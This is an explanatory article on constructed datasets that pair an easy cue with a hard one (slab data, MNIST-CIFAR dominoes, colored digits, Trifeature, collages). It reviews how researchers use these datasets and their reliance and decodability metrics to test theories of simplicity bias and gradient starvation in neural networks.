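# Datasets that pair an easy cue with a hard one, as tests of why neural networks ignore features

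## What are these datasets for?

A neural network can often classify an image correctly using more than one cue, or feature, meaning a property of the input that carries information about the label. To find out why a network uses one cue and not another, researchers build artificial datasets in which every input contains one cue that is easy to learn and one that is hard, and they set how often each cue points to the correct label. Some of these datasets stack a handwritten digit on a photograph. Others color the digits to match the label, or use points instead of images, with coordinates that separate the classes in simple or complicated patterns. Researchers use all of them to test theories of feature suppression, the tendency of a trained network to ignore a useful cue when an easier one is present.

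### The animal and its background

A neural network could identify the cows in most photographs by either their shape or the grass around them, because cows mostly stand on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that appear to classify cows perfectly but fail when the cow stands somewhere unusual, such as a beach. Images from wildlife cameras can cause the same problem. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used images from twenty camera traps, each fixed in one spot, so the background hardly changes between pictures from the same camera and a network can learn the place along with the animal.

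*Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40 to 50% of test images correctly, where guessing would give 11%, so backgrounds do carry information about the class. But that figure depends both on how often the background indicates the class and on how well these particular networks extracted that information, and a better network might score higher on the same backgrounds. Hermann and Lampinen point out in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) that nobody knows or controls how features correlate with labels in ImageNet, the large collection of labeled photographs used in much of this research. So if a network relies on grass, researchers cannot tell from the photographs whether grass was the more reliable cue in training or only the easier one to use.

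It is hard to establish which cue a network used on natural photographs. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) sorted animal photographs by background and tested CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. One CLIP model recognized 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass, which suggests that it relied on the snow. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested another CLIP model on the same collection, hiding regions of each image and measuring how the model's score changed. The model made more mistakes on unusual backgrounds, but the share of mistakes they traced to the background was nearly the same for usual backgrounds (6.23%) and unusual ones (7.26%). Most of the mistakes were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. These results depend on their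 own masking method and are not conclusive, but a drop in accuracy is no longer enough to identify the cue.

A constructed dataset removes much of this uncertainty, because the experimenter decides what the cues are and how reliable each one is.

### How a network learns from a cue

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. For a task with two classes, it turns each input into a single number, the logit. A large positive logit favors one class, a large negative logit favors the other, and a logit near zero barely favors either. The sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), converts the logit u into a probability. For example, a logit of 0 gives 0.5, and 4.6 gives about 0.99.

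Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The common version, stochastic gradient descent, uses a few training examples at each step.

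Under cross-entropy, the pull that an example exerts on the logit of its correct class equals one minus the probability the network assigns to that class. The pull is 0.5 when the probability is 0.5, and falls to 0.01 when the probability reaches 0.99. The network therefore learns almost nothing more from examples it already classifies correctly with confidence. Nothing in the training procedure refers to cows or grass, so the network can use any cue that lowers the loss.

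A cue's predictivity and how easy it is to learn both affect whether a network picks it up. Predictivity is how often the cue, taken alone, indicates the correct label in the training data. With two equally common classes, a predictivity of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The easy cue is the one that a given network learns faster when trained on each cue alone. Which cue is easier can depend on the network. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the location instead of the shape. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it is designed to apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

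The same toy example shows why ordinary testing cannot reveal which cue a network uses. Moons were also smaller than stars, so a rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would have passed a test on similar images. To tell these rules apart, the experimenter needs images in which the cues disagree or one of them is uninformative. Psychologists who work with animals know this problem well. Geirhos and colleagues repeat an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in color, which surprised the researchers because rats have poor color vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for odor.

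When one cue defines the label and another merely goes with it in the training data, researchers call the first the core feature and the second the spurious feature. They call the link between the spurious feature and the label a spurious correlation. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) discusses a common example, sorting birds into water birds and land birds, where the bird's anatomy is the core feature and water in the background is the spurious one. A spurious feature can also be hard to learn. Marty and colleagues built a version of the colored-digit task with a spurious watermark at the edge of each image. The watermark is hard to learn because a network has to memorize a whole bank of arbitrary patterns before it can use the watermark to predict the label.

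### Feature suppression and two accounts of it

Feature suppression means that a network uses or represents a cue less because another predictive cue is present. If a network ignores a cow's shape when grass is available, we can only attribute this to suppression by knowing what the same network would have done with shape if grass had carried no information. If it could not learn the shape even then, it ignored the shape because the task was too difficult, not because grass was present.

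Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple decision rules. On this account, a network identifies cows by the grass around them because a rule about grass is simpler than a rule about the outline of a cow.

Gradient starvation is a proposed explanation for why networks ignore the hard cue. The network uses the easy cue to fit the training examples early, and the gradients from those examples then become too small for it to learn the hard cue.

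The ideas of simplicity bias and gradient starvation often appear together, but simplicity bias is an outcome of training, and gradient starvation is one mechanism that can produce it. An experiment in which the network relies on the easy cue rather than the hard one therefore fits both, and it may also fit mechanisms that don't involve a shortage of gradient.

### Where the idea came from

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, using it for an effect of how frequent features are rather than how simple they are. In their analysis, every example of a class contains one feature, and only a fraction also contain another. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. They proved, under strong simplifying assumptions, that the frequent feature slows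 the learning of the rare one. If a tenth of the examples contain the rare feature, and training stops once the network is 99.99% confident on every example of the class, the network is at most 72% confident on an input with only the rare feature.

In an added experiment, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph, then trained a standard network on the result. It classified altered test images with 100% accuracy and untouched ones with 43.2%, which is below chance for evenly split classes. The network had clearly come to depend on brightness. They concluded that the most frequent feature had kept the network from learning the others, but the experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Brightness was more frequent than whiskers or ears, but it was also far simpler and covered the whole picture. Any of these differences could have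 produced these results.

They also thought starvation might have a benefit. A network that concentrates on frequent features ignores the quirks of individual examples, and they suggested that this may help explain why networks do well on new data. The harm comes when a rare but informative feature later occurs on its own. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a follow-up by Pezeshki and others, replaced frequency with a more general notion of a feature's "strength", and most of the experiments are meant to test this later version.

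Two groups built datasets with cues of controlled difficulty at the same time, in 2020. One was Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Other researchers had used simplicity bias to explain why networks generalize well, but the same networks fail under small changes to their inputs, and the settings in which theorists studied the bias did not reproduce that weakness. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues gave the example of a classifier for white swans and bears. Color distinguishes the two except when the bear is a polar bear, while shape almost always works but requires a more complex rule. Because "simple" had no precise meaning in such cases, they made datasets that gave it one, including slab data, where the experimenter can count the straight pieces a decision boundary needs, and dominoes, which pair a digit with a photograph.

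Hermann and Lampinen instead studied which features a network represents internally, including features it does not need for its task, and how this changes over training. They made images in which they could control the correlations between shape, texture and color, and also used binary strings with one easy and one hard cue.

Both groups used artificial data partly out of necessity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, and that researchers demonstrated simplicity bias on semi-synthetic datasets because features are easier to define there.

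### What such a dataset has to deliver

Shah and colleagues hoped their datasets would serve as a testbed for new training methods. A dataset must meet three requirements to serve as a testbed for explanations as well.

**The dataset must vary one thing at a time.** The brightened dogs fail this requirement, and more careful designs can fail it in less visible ways. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a cue's predictivity from its availability, which is how readily a network extracts and uses the cue, apart from its predictivity. They object that the follow-up paper on gradient starvation combines the two in its definition of "strength". The two are hard to separate in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a theoretical study that also measures availability in trained networks, the measured availability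 of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the true label rose. The number of training examples also matters. Marty and colleagues argue that a network relies on a simple spurious cue when data are scarce and shifts to more predictive, more complex cues as data accumulate, and their experiments with colored digits showed this pattern. Two laboratories using identical cues could therefore report opposite results if they trained on different amounts of data.

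When accuracy collapses after the easy cue is removed, the network may never have learned the hard cue, or it may have learned it but not used it in its decision. These datasets must distinguish the two cases, because a cue that is already inside the network might need only a small correction at the output, whereas a missing cue has to be taught. Researchers therefore measure reliance, which is how much the predictions change when a cue changes or becomes uninformative, separately from decodability, which is how accurately a simple classifier can read the cue from the network's internal activations. Decodability should be compared with that of an untrained network, because a cue can be decodable before any training. Hermann and Lampinen could read color perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a standard image network, before they had trained it.

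Results from a constructed dataset must also help us understand data that nobody constructed. Shah and colleagues only conjectured that their findings hold more widely. The findings may not carry over to photographs, because a typical constructed dataset has a few cues that differ greatly in difficulty and are often perfectly predictive, while a photograph has many cues, most of them reliable only some of the time.

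Checking the conjecture requires knowing what networks rely on in ordinary images, and researchers still disagree about the best-known case, shape versus texture. In earlier experiments that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet often followed the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one cue at a time instead, and concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, replied that weakening shape and weakening texture may destroy different amounts of useful information. They compared blurred images with spatially distorted ones at similar levels of estimated damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more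 accuracy on the blurred images, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture. However, their estimate of damage depends on a fixed set of handcrafted image measurements. They also replaced the operation that Burgert and colleagues had used to disrupt shape, so matching the damage may not fully explain why their result differs. There is not yet an agreed result against which to check predictions from slabs or dominoes about shape and texture in photographs.

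## How are the datasets built, and how is suppression measured?

To make one cue harder than the other, some researchers define difficulty mathematically before they train any networks. Others combine existing image collections, knowing from experience that networks learn some collections sooner than others.

### Slab data

Shah and colleagues assembled their slab data from separate coordinates, each a number between −1 and 1. In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold at zero separates the classes. A noisy linear coordinate is the same, except that a fraction p of the examples, 10% by default, land at random between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever their class. A threshold classifies half of those correctly by luck, so its best possible accuracy is 1 − p/2, or 95%. (The formula in the paper's appendix swaps the two fractions.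 Taken literally, it would put 90% of the examples in the uninformative strip, and the best accuracy would be 55%.)

In a k-slab coordinate, the two classes occupy k alternating bands. With five bands, each band is 0.24 wide and each gap is 0.2 wide. One class has the middle band and the two outermost bands, and the other class has the remaining two. A classifier needs four thresholds along this coordinate to separate the classes.

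Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a coordinate as the smallest number of linear pieces that a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy using only that coordinate. A linear or noisy linear coordinate needs one piece, a 5-slab coordinate needs four, and a 7-slab coordinate needs six.

The bands are also balanced so that both classes have the same variance. In a 5-slab coordinate, for example, the two outermost bands together hold only a quarter of their class. Although a slab coordinate is hard to use fully, one well-placed threshold still classifies about 69% of the examples correctly with these proportions, compared with 50% for guessing.

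The standard input has 50 coordinates, one easy and 49 hard. In LMS-5 ("linear and multiple 5-slabs"), the easy coordinate is linear and the hard ones are 5-slabs, and any one of the 50 is enough to classify every example. In noisy LMS-7, the easy coordinate is noisy linear and the hard ones are 7-slabs. The easy cue has a predictivity of 95% and each hard cue has 100%, so a network that uses only the easy cue will make avoidable mistakes. In MS-(5,7), the easy coordinate is a 5-slab, which was the hard cue in LMS-5, and the hard ones are 7-slabs.

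Shah and colleagues randomly rotate the data before training. Each of the network's 50 inputs is then a mixture of all the original coordinates, so no input carries a cue by itself.

The training sets are large enough (50,000 examples for LMS-5 and 40,000 for LMS-7) that the same networks reach the best possible accuracy on the slabs when the linear coordinate is missing, so a network that ignores the slabs does not lack the data to learn them. The datasets also have few bands, because gradient-based training is known to fail when there are very many. The mathematical proof uses a simplified version called LSN. Its linear coordinate is always −1 or 1, its 3-slab coordinate is 0 for the negative class and −1 or 1 at random for the positive class, and all the other coordinates are noise.

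### Dominoes

For the image version, Shah and colleagues stacked small grayscale handwritten digits from MNIST on top of small color photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A 0 always sits above an automobile, and a 1 above a truck. To make the halves fit, they padded the digit to 32 by 32 pixels and copied it into all three color channels. The stacked image is 64 pixels high and 32 wide. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They also made versions with the digits 1 and 4, and with airplanes and ships, to check that their results did not depend on the choice of classes.

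Both halves of the image, the digit and the photograph, indicate the class perfectly, as every coordinate does in LMS-5. Shah and colleagues liken the digit to the linear coordinate and the photograph to a slab. This is only an analogy, because nobody can count the linear pieces needed to tell an automobile from a truck.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, called such images dominoes and added versions with other lower halves. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used three. The upper half is always a 0 or a 1, and the lower half shows one of the following pairs:

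- the digits 7 and 9
- a coat and a dress, from a collection of clothing pictures called Fashion-MNIST
- a car and a truck

The upper half therefore stays equally easy while the lower half gets harder.

Kirichenko and colleagues also gave the halves different roles. The lower half is the core feature, and the digit in the upper half is a spurious feature that matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, nothing in the training data indicates which half defines the label, and a network can classify every training image correctly using only the digit. At 95%, the digit doesn't match the label in one training image in twenty, so a network can lower its loss by learning the lower half. In the validation and test sets, all four combinations of upper and lower half are equally common.

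### Colored digits

Colored digits are older than slabs or dominoes and were first used for a different purpose. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) used them to test a training method that looks for cues whose relation to the label stays the same across "environments" (sets of data collected under different conditions). They gave each MNIST image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flipped it with a probability of 25% to get the final label. To choose the color, they copied the final label and flipped the copy with a probability of 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Images are red if the copy is 1 and green if it is 0.

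The digit therefore has a predictivity of 75% everywhere. Color has a predictivity of 80% and 90% in the two training environments, but 10% in the test environment. A model that uses only the digit can score at most 75%. If the two training environments are the same size, a model that uses only color scores about 85% in training and 10% in the test.

These numbers make the dataset a poor test of feature suppression, because color is both easier and more predictive. When the two cues conflict in training, color predicts the correct label about 65% of the time. A classifier that minimizes training errors should therefore always follow color, so a network that does the same may not be suppressing anything.

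*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) used a version with five classes and five colors. The digits 0 and 1 form one class, 2 and 3 the next, and so on. Each class has its own color, which appears on 99.5% of its training images. Kirichenko and colleagues used the same design with correlations from 80% to 100%. They gave the remaining training images one of the other four colors at random, and colored the test images with all five at random. This version has no label noise, so the digit always gives the right class and a network that relies on color makes avoidable mistakes, but at 99.5% it makes them on only one training image in 200.

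In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues report that they tried colored digits and abandoned them. The signal in these images splits perfectly across two input channels, which they call "ridiculously simple and unrealistic".

### Trifeature and the binary vectors

Hermann and Lampinen built Trifeature, a dataset in which each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colors. They rotated each shape by up to 45 degrees, placed it at random within a larger image, and rotated the texture separately. They made 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, and from these 100,000 images they can draw training sets with any correlation they want between the features.

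The correlation between shape and color is set by assigning each shape a color and choosing the probability that the shape appears in it. If triangles are assigned red and the probability is 0.5, half of the triangles are red and the rest have a different color picked at random. At 0.1 the cues are uncorrelated, because there are ten colors, and at 1.0 each cue completely determines the other. Texture varies independently, so it shows how training affects a cue that doesn't help with the task. The training images use only seven of the ten values of each cue. The validation images always include a new value of a cue other than the one the network has to classify, such as a color that wasn't in the training images.

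Hermann and Lampinen ranked the three cues by how easy they were to decode from untrained networks. Color was the easiest, followed by shape and then texture. The way the dataset is built does not make any of the cues harder than another.

Each input in their other dataset is a string of 32 bits. The easy cue is in the first 16 bits, and a network can extract it with a single linear layer. The hard cue is the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits in the second half, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither bit alone helps predict the result, so the network needs at least one hidden layer. Hermann and Lampinen define a cue's difficulty by the least complex network that can extract it.

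Each example starts with a label. Each half of the example gets its own copy of that label, which is flipped with probability one minus the intended predictivity, and then a random 16-bit string whose cue matches the result. The XOR cue had a fixed predictivity of 0.9, while the easy cue's ranged from 0.5 to 1. The training set had only 256 examples, and the evaluation set had 512.

The most informative settings are those in which the easy cue is useful but less reliable than the hard one. Suppose the easy cue predicts the label 80% of the time and the hard XOR cue 90%. The cues then conflict in 26% of the examples, and the XOR cue is right in about 69% of those. A network that relies on the easy cue scores 80% when it could have scored 90%, so predictivity cannot explain why it relies on that cue. The hard cue is also the more reliable one in noisy LMS-7, but not in the two-class colored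 digits.

### Collages and the equal-cue test

Teney and colleagues extended the dominoes to four blocks. Each collage contains an MNIST digit (0 or 1), a house number from the SVHN street photographs (also 0 or 1), a piece of clothing (pullover or coat) and a vehicle (automobile or truck), all in grayscale. In the 51,200 training images, every block indicates the label perfectly. In each of the four test sets, only one block is still informative, so a network's score shows whether it can use that block. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *Collages dataset* page also lists versions with two blocks and versions with the blocks in random order.

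They ranked the blocks by training a small network on sets in which only one block was informative. Its accuracy was 99.7% with the digits, 89.7% with the house numbers, 77.4% with the clothing and 68.7% with the vehicles. The blocks therefore differ in how much information the network could use, as well as in difficulty. In principle, the vehicle indicates the label perfectly, but this network received images shrunk to a quarter of their original width and height and could use only part of that information. The ranking is also uncertain. When Teney and colleagues trained many networks together with a penalty for resembling one another, more of them relied on the digits and the clothing than on the other two blocks, even though the house numbers allowed higher accuracy than the clothing.

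Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made several cues equally predictive to find out which ones networks would use. In their method, named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the cues always vary together in the training set. With three classes, for example, each class has its own color, shape and size, so any one of these cues is enough for 100% accuracy. The test set contains every combination of cue values. For each cue, Scimeca and colleagues calculate an "unbiased accuracy", the share of test predictions that match that cue. A network that uses only color scores 100% for color and 33.3% for every other cue.

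Three kinds of network were each trained ten times on simple geometric figures. Unbiased accuracy for color was close to 100% in all three. For the other cues, it stayed at 33.3% in a fully connected network and a vision transformer, while a convolutional network also used scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none dominated. The three cues together could not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training, which suggests that the networks were using something nobody had labeled.

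Scimeca and colleagues explain this order by the complexity of the cues. They looked for the smallest convolutional network that could fit the training labels for each cue with less than 1% error. Color needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They argue that many more weight settings use a simple cue than a complex one, so training is more likely to end at a simple cue. This explanation does not require a shortage of gradient. To test it, they altered the weights of trained networks and trained them again. Networks that used color withstood the largest changes before they switched to another cue, followed by those that used shape, scale and orientation. This is nearly the same order, with shape and scale swapped.

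### What counts as difficult

The table lists the cues in each dataset. Percentages for predictivity refer to the training data, with the easy cue first.

| Dataset | Easy cue | Hard cue | What sets predictivity | What sets difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | Linear coordinate | 5-slab coordinates | All cues at 100% | Linear pieces needed (1 and 4) |
| Noisy LMS-7 | Noisy linear coordinate | 7-slab coordinates | Share of examples in the uninformative strip (95% and 100%) | Linear pieces needed (1 and 6) |
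| MS-(5,7) | 5-slab coordinate | 7-slab coordinates | All cues at 100% | Linear pieces needed (4 and 6) |
| Original dominoes | Digit 0 or 1 | Automobile or truck | Fixed pairing (both 100%) | Choice of image collections |
| Later dominoes | Digit 0 or 1 | Digit 7 or 9, coat or dress, car or truck | Share of images whose halves match (95%, 99% or 100%, and 100%) | Choice of lower half |
| Two-class colored digits | Color | Digit | Probabilities of flipping (80% or 90%, and 75%) | Not controlled |
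| Five-class colored digits | Color | Digit | Share of images in the color of their class (usually 99.5%, and 100%) | Not controlled |
| Trifeature | Color, or shape when paired with texture | Shape, or texture when paired with shape | Probability that the values match (0.1 to 1) | Not set, but estimated from untrained networks |
| Binary vectors | Linear half | XOR half | Probabilities of flipping (50% to 100%, and 90%) | Complexity of the network needed |
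| Collages | MNIST digit | House number, clothing, vehicle | All cues at 100% | Choice of image collections, ranked by the accuracy each allows |
| Equal-cue test (figures) | Color | Scale, shape, orientation | Cues vary together (all 100%) | Not set, but estimated from the parameters needed |

Here, "easy" and "hard" refer to how fast a network learns a cue when trained on it alone, and none of these definitions of difficulty measures that. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), a forerunner of these datasets, comes closer. It pairs a low-level cue with a high-level one (symbols) and reports how many passes through the training data the networks needed for each cue. Symbols took by far the most, and all the other cues took fewer than 100. Researchers could count passes this way for any dataset in the table.

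### Measuring reliance

To measure reliance, researchers change one cue at a time, or test on examples in which the cues conflict.

To measure **randomized accuracy**, Shah and colleagues replace one cue in every test example with the same cue from another example chosen at random, leave the label and the rest of the input unchanged, and test the network again. If accuracy falls to 50% when they randomize the digit, the network's correct answers depended on the digit. If accuracy stays the same when they randomize the vehicle, the network did not need the vehicle. Hermann and Lampinen measure reliance on the binary vectors similarly, by testing each cue on data in which the other is uninformative.

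**Randomized AUC.** A network's logits can change without any of its answers changing, so Shah and colleagues also check how well the logits rank the examples after randomizing a cue. They sort the examples from the highest logit to the lowest. At each point in the list, precision is the share of examples so far that are positive, and recall is the share of all positive examples found so far. AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is 1.0 if every positive example ranks above every negative one, and about 0.5 for a random order when the classes are equally common. (In most other work, AUC refers to the curve of true positives against false positives.) They also compare the logits directly, before and after randomizing the cue.

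To measure **worst-group accuracy**, researchers divide the test examples into groups, one for each combination of cue values, and report the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group. The cues usually conflict in that group.

To measure core-only accuracy, Kirichenko and colleagues replace the digit in the upper half with a black image and test how well the network classifies the lower half, again reporting accuracy for the worst group. They point out that a network may treat a black upper half as a 1, because a handwritten 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Randomizing the digit avoids this problem, because the upper half still contains a normal digit. To find out what accuracy is possible, they also train and test a separate network on images with a black upper half.

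### A worked example

In a set of 1,000 dominoes with a correlation of 95%, half show automobiles and half show trucks. The vehicle defines the label. The digit agrees with the label in 950 images, 475 of each class, and conflicts with it in the other 50, which are 25 automobiles under a 1 and 25 trucks under a 0. Suppose a model ignores the vehicle, reads every digit correctly, and classifies every 0 as an automobile and every 1 as a truck.

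Its ordinary accuracy is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Randomizing the digit lowers accuracy to 50%. Randomizing the vehicle leaves it at 95%, because the labels stay the same. Worst-group accuracy is 0%, since the model gets all 50 conflicting images wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, its average accuracy would be 50%. When the upper half is black, the model gives every image the same answer. If that answer is "truck", it gets all the trucks right and all the automobiles wrong, so core-only accuracy is 50% on average and 0% for the worst group.

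The AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, with trucks as the positive class. The 500 images with a 1 have the highest logits, and 475 of them are trucks, so precision stays at about 0.95 until recall reaches 0.95. That part of the curve contributes 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 to the area. The last 25 trucks are scattered among the 500 images with a 0 and add about 0.034, which brings the total to about 0.94. The AUC stays at 0.94 when the vehicle is random and falls to 0.50 when the digit is random.

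By contrast, another model might use both cues but give the digit more weight. For example, the digit could change the logit by +3 or −3, the vehicle by +1 or −1, and a black upper half by 0.

| Measure | Model that reads only the digit | Model that gives the digit more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy with random digits | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with random vehicles | 95% | 95% |
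| Ordinary AUC | 0.94 | 0.998 |
| AUC with random digits | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AUC with random vehicles | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Core-only accuracy, worst group | 0% | 100% |

The two models give the same answer to every image that contains a digit, so they have the same randomized accuracy and the same worst-group accuracy. A worst-group accuracy of 0% shows that a model follows the digit whenever the two cues conflict, but the model may still be using the vehicle. In this example, the models do differ in AUC and core-only accuracy.

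AUC is less useful in the original dominoes, where the digit always matches the label. If the vehicles were randomized, every image with a 1 would still have a higher logit than every image with a 0, so both models would have an AUC of 1.0. Only the size of the logits would show that the second model uses the vehicle, because about half of them would shrink from 4 to 2 in absolute value. Comparing logits therefore gives stronger evidence than AUC that a network ignores the photograph in these images.

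### Measuring what a network represents

These behavioral measures cannot show whether the model that classifies by the digit alone also contains information about the vehicle. To measure decodability, researchers freeze the trained network, record the activations of one layer, and train a simple classifier, called a decoder, to predict the cue from them. Hermann and Lampinen used a single linear layer as the decoder, and Kirichenko and colleagues used logistic regression, which is also linear.

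The cues must be independent in the decoder's training data. Otherwise, a decoder trained to recognize the vehicle could score well by recognizing the digit. Hermann and Lampinen therefore trained their decoders on images in which the cues were uncorrelated, even when the network had learned from images in which they were correlated. Kirichenko and colleagues trained their decoder on equal numbers of images from all four cue combinations and reported its accuracy on the combination where it did worst.

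Decodability also depends on the layer and the decoder. In an untrained AlexNet, Hermann and Lampinen found that all three Trifeature cues became harder to decode in the later, fully connected layers. A linear decoder may miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, so they also tried decoders with a hidden layer for the binary vectors.

Zhang and colleagues used two other measures of what a network represents. One estimates the mutual information between the activations and each cue, which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the cue. The other, which they call alignment loss, is the average distance between the activations for images with the same class but different colors. A large distance means color strongly affects how the network represents the digit.

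A cue can be highly decodable even if the network did not learn it from its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on only the upper halves of the dominoes, then trained a decoder on the complete images. The decoder identified the lower half, which was absent from the networks' training data, with 92.5% accuracy for the digits 7 and 9, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. A network trained on complete dominoes may therefore have learned nothing about clothing even if its decoded accuracy for coats and dresses is 92%. The same accuracy for cars and trucks would be much better evidence of learning.

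## Does a network ignore the harder cue?

When an easy cue and a hard cue both predict the label perfectly, a network can fit its training data with either. Shah and colleagues found that networks trained from random weights used the easy cue and showed no sign of using the hard one. Other experiments, including one in which the hard cue was more reliable, had less extreme results.

### Equally predictive cues

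Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on LMS-5, which has one easy, linear coordinate and 49 hard, 5-slab coordinates. (A recurrent network processes its input as a sequence.) They then randomized either the easy coordinate or all the hard ones and measured the AUC, which is 1.0 for perfect classification and about 0.5 for chance. They repeated the experiment on MS-(5,7) and the original dominoes.

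| Dataset | Networks | AUC with the easy cue randomized | AUC with all hard cues randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Dominoes | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

The four networks in the last row are standard convolutional networks for photographs. Other pairs of digits and vehicles gave nearly the same results.

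The logits are a more sensitive test than AUC, and their distribution hardly changed either. In a fully connected network with 100 hidden units, the logits of the positive examples had the same distribution before and after Shah and colleagues randomized every slab. When they randomized the photographs in the dominoes, the distributions before and after overlapped almost completely.

The same networks could learn the slabs when the linear coordinate was missing, and GoogLeNet could tell automobiles from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. Whether a network uses a cue depends on what else is in the input. Networks ignored the 5-slab coordinates in LMS-5, where a linear coordinate was available, but relied entirely on a 5-slab coordinate in MS-(5,7), where all the other coordinates were 7-slabs.

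Shah and colleagues found that a fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units relied only on the one linear coordinate in its data, even with 249 hard ones available. A smaller network did the same when given one linear coordinate and one 7-slab coordinate.

Using many cues would have made these networks much harder to fool. A change of fixed size can flip the answer of a classifier that uses one coordinate, but if the classifier averages the evidence from all d coordinates, an attacker must alter a large share of them, and the size of the necessary change grows in proportion to √d. Shah and colleagues tested what their networks were most sensitive to by searching for a single small change that would ruin a network's accuracy when added to every input. For LMS-5, 99.6% of the change fell on the linear coordinate, and for the dominoes, 99.3% fell on the pixels of the digit.

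The networks in these runs might have come to use the hard cue if training had continued. Shah and colleagues allowed up to 500 passes through the data but stopped as soon as the training loss fell below 0.01, when a network is about 99% confident in the correct class. A network that can fit every example with the digit may reach that point before it learns much about vehicles.

### Networks that already use the hard cue

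Shah and colleagues also started from a network that already relied on the hard cue. They trained it on 7-slab coordinates alone until it reached 100% accuracy, then substituted a linear coordinate for one the network did not use and continued training. In other runs, they started from mixtures of this network's weights and random weights.

When at least half of the mixture was random, the network ended up using only the linear coordinate. With a smaller random share, it kept using the slabs, but much less than before. Even with no random share, the network began to use the linear coordinate as well. Shah and colleagues suggest that this happened because its training loss was not quite zero at the start, so using the new cue could still reduce it.

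*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect with textures laid over CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks relied on the texture less, or later, if it predicted the label poorly early in training. Further training on images with a predictive texture quickly undid the benefit. Blurring or otherwise degrading the images did not reliably help while the texture still predicted the label.

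Giving the hard cue a head start can therefore weaken a network's preference for the easy one, but it did not remove that preference in these experiments.

### A theorem for one linear and one 3-slab coordinate

Shah and colleagues proved that a simple network ignores a slab coordinate under certain conditions. The proof uses LSN, the simplified slab data, with d coordinates. The linear coordinate x₁ equals the label y (1 or −1), x₂ is the 3-slab coordinate, and the rest are noise. The network has one layer of k hidden units:

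f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ)

ReLU(u) equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, so each hidden unit is either on or off for a given example. Training changes only the weights w, so each output weight vⱼ keeps its random starting value of 1/√k or −1/√k.

According to the theorem, training produces a network that makes almost no errors on new data and gives almost all its weight to the linear coordinate. Each hidden unit's weight on the linear coordinate ends up close to 2/√k in size. Its weight on the slab coordinate is at most of order 1/(√(dk) log d), which is smaller by a factor of order √d log d. The same limit applies to a typical noise coordinate, so the network may give the slab coordinate, a perfectly predictive cue, no more weight than noise.

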